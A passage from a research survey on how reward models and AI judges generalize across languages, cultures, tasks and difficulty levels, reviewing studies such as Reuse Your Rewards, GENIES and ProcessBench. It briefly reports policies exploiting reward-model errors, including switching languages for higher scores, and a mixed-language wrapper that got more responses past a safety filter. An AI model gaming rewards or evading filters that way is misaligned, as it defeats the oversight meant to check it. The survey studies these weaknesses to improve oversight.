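This worked far better than any other adaptation they tried. DPO's win rate on news rose from 38.3% to 78.5% for Llama and from 40.1% to 72.3% for OLMo. In the safety test, the share of replies about violence that passed the filter rose from 35.5% to 95.5% for Llama trained with KTO. Using a tenth of the pseudo-labelled summaries gave nearly the same win rates as using all 287,000.

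These gains came with a loss of diversity. With SFT and the three direct methods, the 16 summaries of an article became almost identical in meaning. Summaries of unrelated articles also followed one template, which opened with "The article discusses" whether the subject was food trends or football rules. GRPO offered a better compromise, with a win rate of 80.2% and a diversity of 0.25. Fine-tuning on human-written text from both domains before training on Reddit preferences also offered a better compromise, giving DPO a news win rate of 68.5% and a diversity of 0.21. This approach requires good human-written examples from the target domain, but no preference labels.

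The win rates probably overstate what pseudo-labels achieved, because the training labels and the test applied almost the same standard. The training taught models to write like Llama-3.3-70B rather than like the human references. GPT-5-nano then compared their responses with human references, and in a check on 200 target pairs, it preferred Llama-3.3-70B's responses at least 96% of the time. If the two large models favor qualities that people don't, the smaller models would have learned those qualities and the judge would have rewarded them.

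Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on 60 engineering and 60 cooking answers. Individual raters agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs that were not ties, about as often as they agreed with each other. This supports using the judge as a stand-in for an average reader, but the raters were not required to have any expertise. Models trained on engineering questions often answered cooking questions like engineers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one of these models explained how the vegetables keep dripping fat from smoking and catching fire, while models also trained on cooking text mentioned stock and gravy. The judge often rated both styles helpful.

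Pseudo-labels can also come from the source data. In robot control, *PrefO2O* (2026) uses optimal transport, the matching procedure behind W₁, to transfer preferences from labelled tasks to a new one. Labels made this way copy the source domain's standard, so they would be wrong wherever the new domain's standard differs. A stronger model can add knowledge that the source labels lack, as Llama-3.3-70B did for news summaries. But no stronger model exists to label work at the limit of what the best models can do.

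## Experiments across languages

Wu and Choudhury changed how a reward model trains so that it would work better in Korean, Thai and Chinese. Leaving the reward model unchanged takes fewer resources. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings in one language and used them as they were to improve language models that write in another. This was the first broad test of such transfers, and they also looked for a way to predict which ones work best.

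### Borrowing a reward model

The study covered two tasks. For summarization, people had rated single summaries as good or bad in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For open-ended dialogue, people had compared pairs of replies in English, Spanish and Russian. Unlike the labels on DIAL's translated data, these ratings came from each language separately, so the standard of judgment could also differ between languages.

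Each language model first learned from written examples in the target language. A reward model from another language then improved its output through reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning was ineffective on the dialogue data, so all the dialogue results come from best-of-n.

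The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the improved output to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. With human judges, borrowed reward models reached win rates above 70% in the best cases. People judged only some language pairs, on 100 or 250 prompts each. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L, judged the rest. They agreed with people on 59% to 69% of comparisons, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks.

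Developers could instead translate the source ratings and train a new reward model on the translations. Across all 30 pairs of different languages in the summarization task, best-of-n had an average win rate of 58.8% with a borrowed reward model and 57.5% with one trained on translations. The difference is small, but borrowing also takes less work, because one reward model serves every target language.

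Sometimes a reward model trained on ratings in another language beat one trained on the target language's own ratings. A theory in which distance between domains can only add error does not predict this. Wu and colleagues suggest that the foreign model acts as regularization. For example, a reward model trained on Turkish ratings might accidentally learn to favour certain Turkish words. A language model that writes Turkish can raise its score by using those words, but one that writes Vietnamese almost never produces them, so it can't exploit the error.

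They offer three pieces of evidence, all weak. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model was also the judge, as one would expect if the native-trained policies were exploiting its errors. But a policy trained to maximize a reward model's score will do well by that score whether or not it exploits errors. Reward models trained on translations did slightly worse than foreign ones, although both learned from the same ratings, but translation errors could explain that. The third check used a bag-of-words model, which predicts the reward from the words in a text and ignores their order. It explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to explain much.

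### The search for a predictor

A developer who wants to borrow a reward model has to choose a source language, and the model's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide. Wu and colleagues measured how well each reward model predicted human ratings in each target language. They ranked the sources by this accuracy and by the win rates they produced, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of sources in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average tau was 0.1, which means that the two rankings agreed on about 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

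This ranking used labels from the target language, which a developer in our situation would not have. Therefore, even a perfect label-free estimate of accuracy would have been nearly useless for choosing a source here.

The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate on Vietnamese summaries as a rule that always gives the most common rating, yet it was an effective source for transfer to other languages. Reward models for dialogue sometimes predicted human choices less accurately than a rule based only on length, but best-of-n with those models still improved the replies. The Turkish reward model was the most accurate in its own language but was not the best source. The gap between training and validation performance, a sign of overfitting, did not match the ranking of sources either.

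The other candidates needed no preference labels from the target language:

- **Pretraining frequency.** Russian was the second most common of the six languages in the base model's training text, but it was generally a poor source. The amounts of fine-tuning and preference data did not match the ranking either.
- **Typology.** A database of the world's languages records features such as word order and sound systems. Wu and colleagues tested whether transfer worked better between languages that share a feature. Of 123 features, none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Four were significant without it, fewer than the six that chance alone would produce on average. In reinforcement learning for English summaries, the most helpful foreign reward model was the Vietnamese one, although the two languages are unrelated.
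- **Policy divergence.** The KL divergence between the improved model and the original showed no clear relation to the win rate.

Policy divergence measures how far training moved the language model. The classical bound instead uses the distance between two languages, which Wu and colleagues did not test. For fine-tuned networks, that distance would probably be near its maximum for every pair of languages, as in the vacuous English–Korean bound, so it couldn't be used to rank the pairs.

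Noise could explain some of these failures, since there were only six languages and many win rates were close. But the ranking of source languages was fairly stable across targets, especially with best-of-n, so there was something to predict. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the source that worked best for other targets. English was most often the best source.

That recommendation may not hold for other kinds of training. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) measured how well gains from reinforcement learning in one language transfer to others. Much of the improvement transferred, but English was often not the best training language. For two of the nine base models, training in Bengali gave the best transfer to Chinese.

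### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A bound on target error limits how often a reward model misjudges pairs, but the win rate depends on which pairs it misjudges. Suppose a language model writes four replies whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. One reward model ranks them A, D, C, B. It gets three of the six pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, but best-of-4 returns the best reply. Another ranks them B, A, C, D. It gets only one pair wrong, so its accuracy is 83%, but best-of-4 returns the second-best reply. A developer using best-of-4 should prefer the first reward model, even though the second is better by the theory's measure.

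With perfect accuracy, this problem disappears for best-of-n, because the top-scoring response is always the best one. Reinforcement learning also requires the scores to differ enough from one another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. If V is the average variance of those scores, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

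A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have low variance. For example, it might rank all the policy's usual responses correctly but score them all between 0.50 and 0.51, and use the rest of its range for responses the policy almost never writes. The policy then gets almost no signal about which of its usual responses to write more often.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models, and built a sixth that was perfectly accurate but had low variance. After one pass through the prompts, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on other models' responses. The perfectly accurate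 model partly explains these negative correlations, because it was designed to combine high accuracy with slow learning. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Variance is an attractive predictor for a domain without labels because a developer can compute it from unlabelled prompts and the policy's own responses. But it can't show whether the policy is learning the right thing, since reversing the sign of every score leaves the variance unchanged. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

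The comparison between the five trained models also involves a domain shift. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76.2% accurate on such responses but 58.7% accurate on the policy's own. The one trained only on the policy's responses was 63.0% accurate on other models' responses and 66.0% accurate on the policy's. A standard benchmark would therefore rank the first model higher, even though it is less accurate on the policy's responses. Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy on existing summaries and replies rather than on what their language models wrote, which may partly explain why accuracy predicted so little.

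Other studies agree that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training:

- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.
- In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.
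- *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built on a different base model from the policy, or trained on different prompts, could score well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but do worse in reinforcement learning.
- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings from three benchmarks with results after training or best-of-n. The rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.37.
- *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The correlation between accuracy and the trained policy's performance was between 0.22 and 0.38. On one benchmark, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95.

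The accuracies in the last study's main comparison all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. Accuracy does not reliably separate the candidates a developer would choose between, though it would surely separate a 90% reward model from a 55% one.

Domain adaptation theory addresses the gap between source and target, but even a tight bound on target error would not show how much a policy would improve. This second gap, between target error and policy improvement, matters less when the overseer only checks finished work, because each misjudged pair is then itself a failure.

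### A predictor that worked for toxicity

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) had more success with prediction in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train language models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were designed to provoke toxic text, and sampled 25 continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

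In mGPT, Li and colleagues traced the transfer to 36 internal units, called neurons, that promote toxic words. These neurons are active in many languages, and English training made them less active in all of those languages. When they suppressed the neurons directly, without preference training, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This suggested a way to predict transfer. If English training works through shared neurons, it should work best for languages that the model represents in the same way as English. Li and colleagues measured this with bilingual sentence retrieval:

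1. Take 200 prompts that exist in both English and the target language.
2. Record the model's internal vector for each one.
3. For each target-language prompt, find the English prompt with the most similar vector.
4. Count how often this is the correct translation, and average over the model's layers.

Retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity at 0.73 (p < 0.01), so it accounted for about half the variation between languages. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

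Retrieval also avoids a weakness of the classical divergence, which compares the overall distributions of two languages without checking whether each text matches its translation. If a network gives every text the same vector, the divergence is zero, but retrieval accuracy is only 1 in 200. The impossibility results show that no method can distinguish a good match from a reversed one using unlabelled text alone. Translated pairs add information about which inputs correspond across languages. A developer still has to assume that a text and its translation deserve the same judgment, which is more plausible for toxicity than for many other standards.

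Li and colleagues calculated the correlation on the languages whose results it explains, and did not test whether it predicts transfer to new ones. The four languages with the smallest falls in toxicity also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, so the amount of text might have predicted the falls almost as well. The researchers measured toxicity with an automatic classifier that supports only fairly well-resourced languages.

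The study's results are compatible with the negative results from *Reuse Your Rewards* because the two papers asked different questions. Li and colleagues kept the source fixed and predicted which target languages would benefit most, while *Reuse Your Rewards* looked for the best source for each target. In the studies of sentiment and image classifiers, divergence likewise predicted which targets would be hard but not which model would do best on a given target. Transfer also depends on the task, so a measure of similarity between two languages can't be enough to predict it. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies found little transfer across languages from training models to refuse malicious requests.

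### Benchmarks translated from English

Newer reward models rank translated responses well. The standard test is *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark made by machine-translating about 2,900 English preference pairs into 23 languages and removing bad translations by hand. Compared with English, accuracy fell by 3% on average for language models acting as judges and by more than 8% for conventional reward models. The largest fall was 13%. Accuracy was higher for languages with more training data and for better translations.

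Across the models tested, English accuracy had a correlation of 0.92 with average accuracy in the other languages. This resembles the linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, and it means that choosing the reward model with the best English score works well on this test. But the translated pairs keep their English labels, so the test doesn't capture any differences in what speakers of other languages prefer.

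In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that English training data can work better than translated data, even for tests in the language of the translation. They trained some reward models on 86,000 English preference pairs and others on translations of the same pairs. On translated benchmarks in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, the English-trained models scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher on average. In Chinese, they scored 11 to 14 points lower on ordinary chat but 17 to 27 points higher on reasoning. Wu and Choudhury had found the opposite with translated Reddit answers, but their test pairs came from the same forums as their training pairs, which gave the model trained in the target language an advantage it lacked in Hong and Lee's study.

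Hong and colleagues attribute their result to how much training changed the network's representation. They took the vectors for one passage in five languages and measured how similar their directions were. Training on English changed this similarity least, and training on Korean increased it most. Reward models with larger increases also tended to be less accurate. This appears to conflict with the classical bound, which is a reason to make the domains look alike. But the measure can't show whether vectors became more alike because the network captures their shared meaning or because it has lost the details that distinguish one text from another.

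*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) applied an English-trained reward model to many languages. The reward model, built on a multilingual base, scored 88.2% on M-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 83.5%. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses in the target language. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, and trained on these pairs with DPO. With one judge, a 9-billion-parameter model then beat its original version in all seven main languages, with win rates from 53.8% to 58.4%. With another judge, the margins were smaller, and a smaller model got slightly worse in Danish and English.

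They argue that the method works because it needs only the order of responses within each language. It doesn't matter if the reward model's scores are higher in one language than in another.

### Higher scores for rarer languages

That difference matters a great deal when a developer uses the scores themselves. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four language-model judges the same content in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web received higher scores. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English was at the bottom.

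Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal when a reward model scores one language higher than another, because both responses in a pair get the same boost. On safety prompts, one Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With a single cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One response that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a cut-off between those scores would block it in English and pass it in Ukrainian. A proof that the reward model ranks Ukrainian pairs accurately would therefore not show that such a filter is safe.

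A separate cut-off for each language would help, but users can mix languages. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English wrapper, and a language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. The share of accepted responses rose from 50% to 75%. They also warn that a model trained with reinforcement learning could learn to switch languages to get higher rewards.

The models gave higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but uncertainty did not explain the whole difference between languages. A developer without labels can at least measure the size of the shift easily by scoring translations of the same responses, provided that the translations deserve equal scores.

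### Judgments from native speakers

Tests with native speakers' judgments are rarer and give worse results. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), models answered prompts in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators with native or near-native skills compared 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie. The best of twelve language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 68.8% of the annotators' labels. Always giving the most common label for each language and criterion would match 66.0%, and none of the other eleven judges exceeded that.

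Most of the safety and truthfulness labels were ties, which the judges chose too rarely, but the judges weren't guessing. On a measure that weights the two responses and ties equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4, while always giving the same answer scored 28.3. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Agreement with annotators was highest in Hindi, ahead of English, so the amount of training data for a language did not predict agreement. Hindi annotators almost never marked ties on quality or naturalness, which may have made their labels easier to match. The differences between languages are uncertain because each non-English set used only 19 or 20 prompts and only one annotator labelled each pair.

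Agreement between judges would have given false reassurance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the five best judges agreed with each other at 0.46 and with the annotators at 0.28. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the annotators disagreed with it.

Most of the world's languages have little data for checking any of this. According to *mR3* (2025), the MM-Eval benchmark covers 18 languages in its main sets and 122 in an additional one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found only three languages from sub-Saharan Africa: Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. Eight of the papers did not check their judges against human or other trusted labels, and three of those eight used judges on text in low-resource languages, where there is least reason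 to trust them.

### Preferences that differ between cultures

Concept shift is most likely where the right answer depends on the culture. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for ten cultures. Its questions cover common knowledge, values, safety and idioms, and a reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four. The best model was right 76.5% of the time. Questions about values, many of them based on an international survey, were the hardest. Further tests suggested that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on an understanding of it.

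English scores were a poor guide to overall performance on this benchmark. Among the ten best models overall, the one with the highest English score, 77.5%, ranked tenth, while the top model scored only 71.5% in English. This comparison may slightly understate the value of English scores because it leaves out weaker models, which may do badly in every language. Still, the strong correlation on translated pairs doesn't guarantee that choosing a model by its English score will work well when the standard varies by culture.

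Zhang and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model with reinforcement learning, then tested it on questions about different cultures. M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, and the relation was not statistically significant. CARB accuracy explained more than 60%. Accuracy can therefore help predict training results when the test pairs resemble the work that the reward model will oversee. CARB had an advantage because the final tests were also about culture, but a developer would also want a benchmark that matches the intended use. Building such a benchmark requires trusted answers from every target culture, so this method cannot predict generalization to cultures without labels.

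## Experiments across tasks and difficulty levels

A developer without trusted answers in the target domain can measure transfer across a similar shift that has labels on both sides. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) compares this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. If a reward model learns from simple mathematics and then judges university problems well, it is more likely to judge problems that are too hard for anyone to label. The test is only as useful as the match between the test shift and the real one, so GENIES includes many kinds of shift.

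### Sixty-nine shifts

GENIES was the widest early test of how reward models generalize. It covered 69 shifts from one dataset to another. For each shift, it trained a LLaMA model (LLaMA-30B in the main experiments) on about 650 instructions, each with a good and a bad response, then tested whether the model could pick the good response in the other dataset. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 94% of the labels on average, but with only 61% in a dataset whose labels mark which Reddit comment got more votes.

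Low accuracy in a new domain can mean that the reward model learned the wrong thing, or that the underlying language model doesn't understand the domain at all. To separate these, Clymer and colleagues define elicitation:

elicitation = S / T

S is the target accuracy of the model trained on source labels. T, a proxy for the model's capability, is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on up to 650 target labels with the best available method. A related measure, differential elicitation, is (S − Z) / T, where Z is the model's accuracy before training. If S is 84%, T is 97% and Z is 70%, elicitation (S / T) is 87% but differential elicitation is only 14%, because the model had most of its ability before training.

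Six of the eight categories contain large shifts that are not designed to cause any particular mistake, and the reward models did well on these. Training on Python programming gave 84% accuracy on questions about US history. Training on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language, and training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% on much harder ones.

The other two categories test for specific mistakes. In one dataset, an instruction forbids something but mentions a reward for doing it, such as $100 for answering in capital letters. LLaMA-30B, trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions, often chose the forbidden response. It also chose accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and it repeated common human misconceptions. In another shift, the good response was always the shorter one in the source and the longer one in the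 target, and the reward model kept choosing short responses.

Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts, from both groups, into a benchmark and tried seven training methods on it. The table compares three of these methods with the untrained model.

| Method | Accuracy when trained and tested on the same dataset | Differential elicitation on the 15 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mean shift | 86% | 12% |
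| LoRA fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −1% |
| Untrained model | 55% | 0% |

Mass mean shift scored 12%, the best of the seven methods. A method that reached the model's full capability on every shift would score 48%. Mass mean shift subtracts the average internal vector of the bad responses from that of the good ones, and scores new responses by how well they line up with the difference. Its score corresponds to an accuracy of only about 63%, and on six of the 15 shifts it was close to chance or below it. LoRA, the standard method, trains a small set of added weights. It was more accurate than mass mean shift within a dataset but less accurate across datasets, so a developer choosing between the two by their accuracy on held-out source labels would have picked the one that generalized worse.

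### What predicted success

The best predictor of where the reward models would fail was the untrained model's accuracy. Even before training, a language model can choose between two responses by picking the one it gives a higher probability. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of this rule on the target had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of the trained reward model, which accounts for about half of the variation. The two also made similar mistakes. The reward model matched the untrained model's choice on 70% of target pairs, but chose the correct response on only 66%.

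Measuring how often likely text is right also takes target labels, so this isn't a label-free estimate. It is more useful as a warning to developers who know in advance that the right answers in some domain are unusual, for instance because they contradict a popular belief. They should expect a reward model to do badly there.

The warning also depends on the source data. The reward models do not seem to have simply learned to choose the likelier text from their training pairs, where that rule was right 78% of the time for the large shifts and 67% for the targeted ones. How well the rule worked on a source barely predicted how many mistakes the reward model shared with it on the target (r = 0.2). When Clymer and colleagues trained on datasets where the likelier response was mostly wrong, the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the rule's accuracy on the target disappeared.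 It did not turn negative, as it should have if the reward models had just learned the opposite rule. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training more easily picks up features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable and helpful persona, but they call their evidence for this weak.

The model's capability on the target had almost no correlation with success (r below 0.07). This doesn't show that capability is irrelevant, because it was close to 100% on most shifts and so varied too little to correlate with success. But capability alone is not enough, since LLaMA-30B could learn to separate good from bad responses in nearly every target when it had target labels, and often didn't do so without them.

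The accuracy of smaller models best predicted the accuracy of LLaMA-30B. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with that of LLaMA-13B, 0.90 with LLaMA-7B and 0.74 with OpenLLaMA-3B. A developer could therefore use a small model to test a shift with little compute before training a large reward model. This doesn't help where no labels exist, because the small model's accuracy is also unknown. The four models are also within a factor of ten in size. OpenLLaMA-3B is a separate reproduction of LLaMA, so its lower correlation may come from different pretraining rather than from its size.

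Model size itself helped only on the large, harmless shifts. On the shifts that target specific mistakes, bigger models did no better on average, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the likely-text rule.

### Why apparent distance misleads

Python and US history have almost nothing in common on the surface, and a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. An everyday question with a $100 offer attached looks much more like the training data, so a developer who ranked the two targets by distance would have put them in the wrong order.

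The relevant comparison is between rules that fit the source, such as "follows the instruction" and "is likely text". Suppose these two rules pick different responses in 20% of programming pairs and 20% of history pairs. A reward model that wrongly learned "is likely text" would then be 80% accurate on both subjects. If the rules disagree on 80% of the pairs with a bribe, its accuracy on those pairs falls to 20%. In the classical bound, the gap in disagreement between the two rules, measured from programming, is 0 for history and 0.60 for the bribes.

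The bound can't make this distinction, because for a fully fine-tuned network half the divergence is near 1 for both targets, as it was for English and Korean. It could become informative for a narrower hypothesis class, limited to the rules that the network is likely to learn. GENIES suggests that these include rules based on how likely, long or agreeable a text is.

If the reward model has learned to choose likely text, a developer could not find the problem from unlabelled target pairs, because the model's choices would fit that rule in both the source and the target. Several copies of the model would have the same bias, so agreement-on-the-line would miss it too. Clymer and colleagues found the failures by writing pairs in which two rules favour different responses. These pairs are easy to label, because whoever writes the instruction "don't use capital letters" already knows which response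 follows it.

A few target labels can also help a lot. On some shifts, including one that tested whether the model goes along with a user's mistake, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples from the target was enough to change the result dramatically. Adding target examples was far less effective on the length shift, where the reward model still preferred short responses even when a tenth of its training data favoured long ones, possibly because it memorised the exceptions instead of unlearning the rule.

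### From easy problems to hard ones

Difficulty is the shift that matters most when an overseer has to judge work beyond its labellers' ability. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave the optimistic case. They taught open models of up to 70 billion parameters with easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using four question-answering datasets that ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and general trivia. Six of their seven measures of difficulty came from people, such as school grade, and one came from a model's own loss. Their measure of success is

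supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

with all three accuracies measured on hard questions. If a model gets 50% before training, 70% after training on hard questions and 66% after training on easy ones, it recovers 16/20 = 80% of the gap. In most of their experiments the figure was between 70% and 100%. They also argue that easy labels can be the better purchase even for a developer who only cares about hard questions, because hard labels cost more and contain more errors.

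These models answered questions, mostly by choosing among given options, whereas an overseer has to judge someone else's answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested both abilities on harder material. It used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five levels. The study provided solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The table shows the accuracy of models that wrote one solution per problem on a test set of 500 problems from all levels.

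| Model | Source of training solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | PRM800K | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| Llemma 7B | MetaMath | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Llemma 34B | PRM800K | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Llemma 34B | MetaMath | 35.4% | 32.2% |

The largest loss from leaving out the hard solutions was 3.2 points. The test set includes easy problems, which dilute the loss. If the whole loss fell on levels 4 and 5, which make up about 55% of MATH, it would be nearly six points on those levels. Losses were larger with the better training solutions from MetaMath. Sun and colleagues suspect that poor solutions teach a model little beyond the format of the task, so leaving out the hard ones does less harm.

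They then trained reward models on the easy levels and used them to choose among solutions to all the problems. An outcome reward model scores whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step. Weighted voting adds up the rewards of the sampled solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A reward model can help here without being very accurate. Suppose four of nine solutions reach the right answer and five share a wrong one, so a simple majority vote would pick the wrong answer. If the reward model gives the right solutions an average reward of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.4, the totals are 2.4 and 2.0, and weighted voting picks the right answer.

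With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%, even though it had no human labels above level 3. A similar model that took a simple majority vote over 256 solutions reached 46.0%. It used fewer solutions, but majority voting usually gains little from more samples at that point. Reinforcement learning with a process reward model trained on easy problems brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0%. According to Sun and colleagues, such training can beat both supervised training and reinforcement learning on final answers for all five levels.

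This may work because a hard problem needs a longer solution, but many of its steps are the same kind of algebra as in an easy problem, so the shift is smaller for steps than for whole solutions. Longer solutions still leave more room for error. If a reward model judges 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 90% of five-step solutions but in only 67% of twenty-step solutions. A research proposal or a legal argument may not break into familiar steps. DIAL, which moved from essay fragments to whole essays, closed only 18% of the gap to a model with essay labels.

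Later tests were less encouraging. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions, or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a model that never reports an error scores zero. A process reward model trained on labelled steps from MATH problems scored 62.6 on MATH, 50.7 on one set of Olympiad problems and 44.3 on another. Other public process reward models also tended to fail on problems harder than their training data. Some of this drop would remain even after training on Olympiad labels, because those problems are also harder for the underlying model. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of poor generalization would require a measure like elicitation, which needs Olympiad labels.

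The conflict with Sun and colleagues' results is partly due to measurement. They judged their reward models by the answers that voting produced, not by accuracy on steps, and a reward model that has lost a good deal of accuracy can still decide a close vote.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) challenged the broader claim. It replaced human ratings of difficulty with estimates from item response theory, a method from educational testing, applied to the answers of thousands of language models on six datasets. In the simplest version, a model answers a question correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the two responses. On this scale, transfer across difficulty levels was often limited, and neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains over the whole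 range.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A college-level fact is hard for most people but easy for a model that has read the textbook, so a shift from third grade to college may add little difficulty for the model. Both kinds of difficulty matter for oversight, because human difficulty determines which labels exist and model difficulty determines where the overseer makes mistakes. The danger is in tasks that are hard for both people and the model, and grade level does little to identify them.

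### Process reward models outside mathematics

Most process reward models are trained on mathematics, where wrong steps are relatively easy to identify. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested such models in other subjects and found that they performed poorly. On law questions, weighted voting with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a reward model trained on mathematics, beat simple majority voting by 1.3%. Weighted voting with VersaPRM, which they trained on synthetic reasoning in many fields, beat it by 7.9%. Most of the gain in law therefore depended on training data from outside mathematics.

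This result differs from GENIES, where training on code was enough for US history, probably because the bad responses were produced differently. In GENIES, they often came from ChatGPT, which was instructed to write responses that failed the task without being obviously poor, and the more probable text was often the right choice. In weighted voting, the same model writes all the solutions, and it assigns high probability to its wrong ones too, so fluency gives a reward model little help. The reward model has to recognise a misapplied legal rule, and training on algebra doesn't teach it to do that.

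Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it implies that a transfer test will overrate an overseer of a single strong model if the test's bad responses come from other sources. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the policy learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. Clymer and colleagues similarly caution that average accuracy, which their benchmark measures, is not enough when a reward model trains another model, because the reward model would have to be accurate even in the worst case.

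### The reward model inside DPO

Although DPO uses no separate reward model, the language model it trains contains an implicit one. The reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₁(y | x) )

where π is the trained model, π₁ is the model it started from and β sets the scale. With β = 0.1, suppose training makes one response e^5 ≈ 148 times more likely and another 148 times less likely. Their rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry model the first has a σ(1) = 73% chance of being better. Some developers use this reward to label new pairs for further training, which makes the model its own overseer.

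*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward model with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. The two fitted the training data about equally well, but across five datasets with distribution shifts, the implicit model was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

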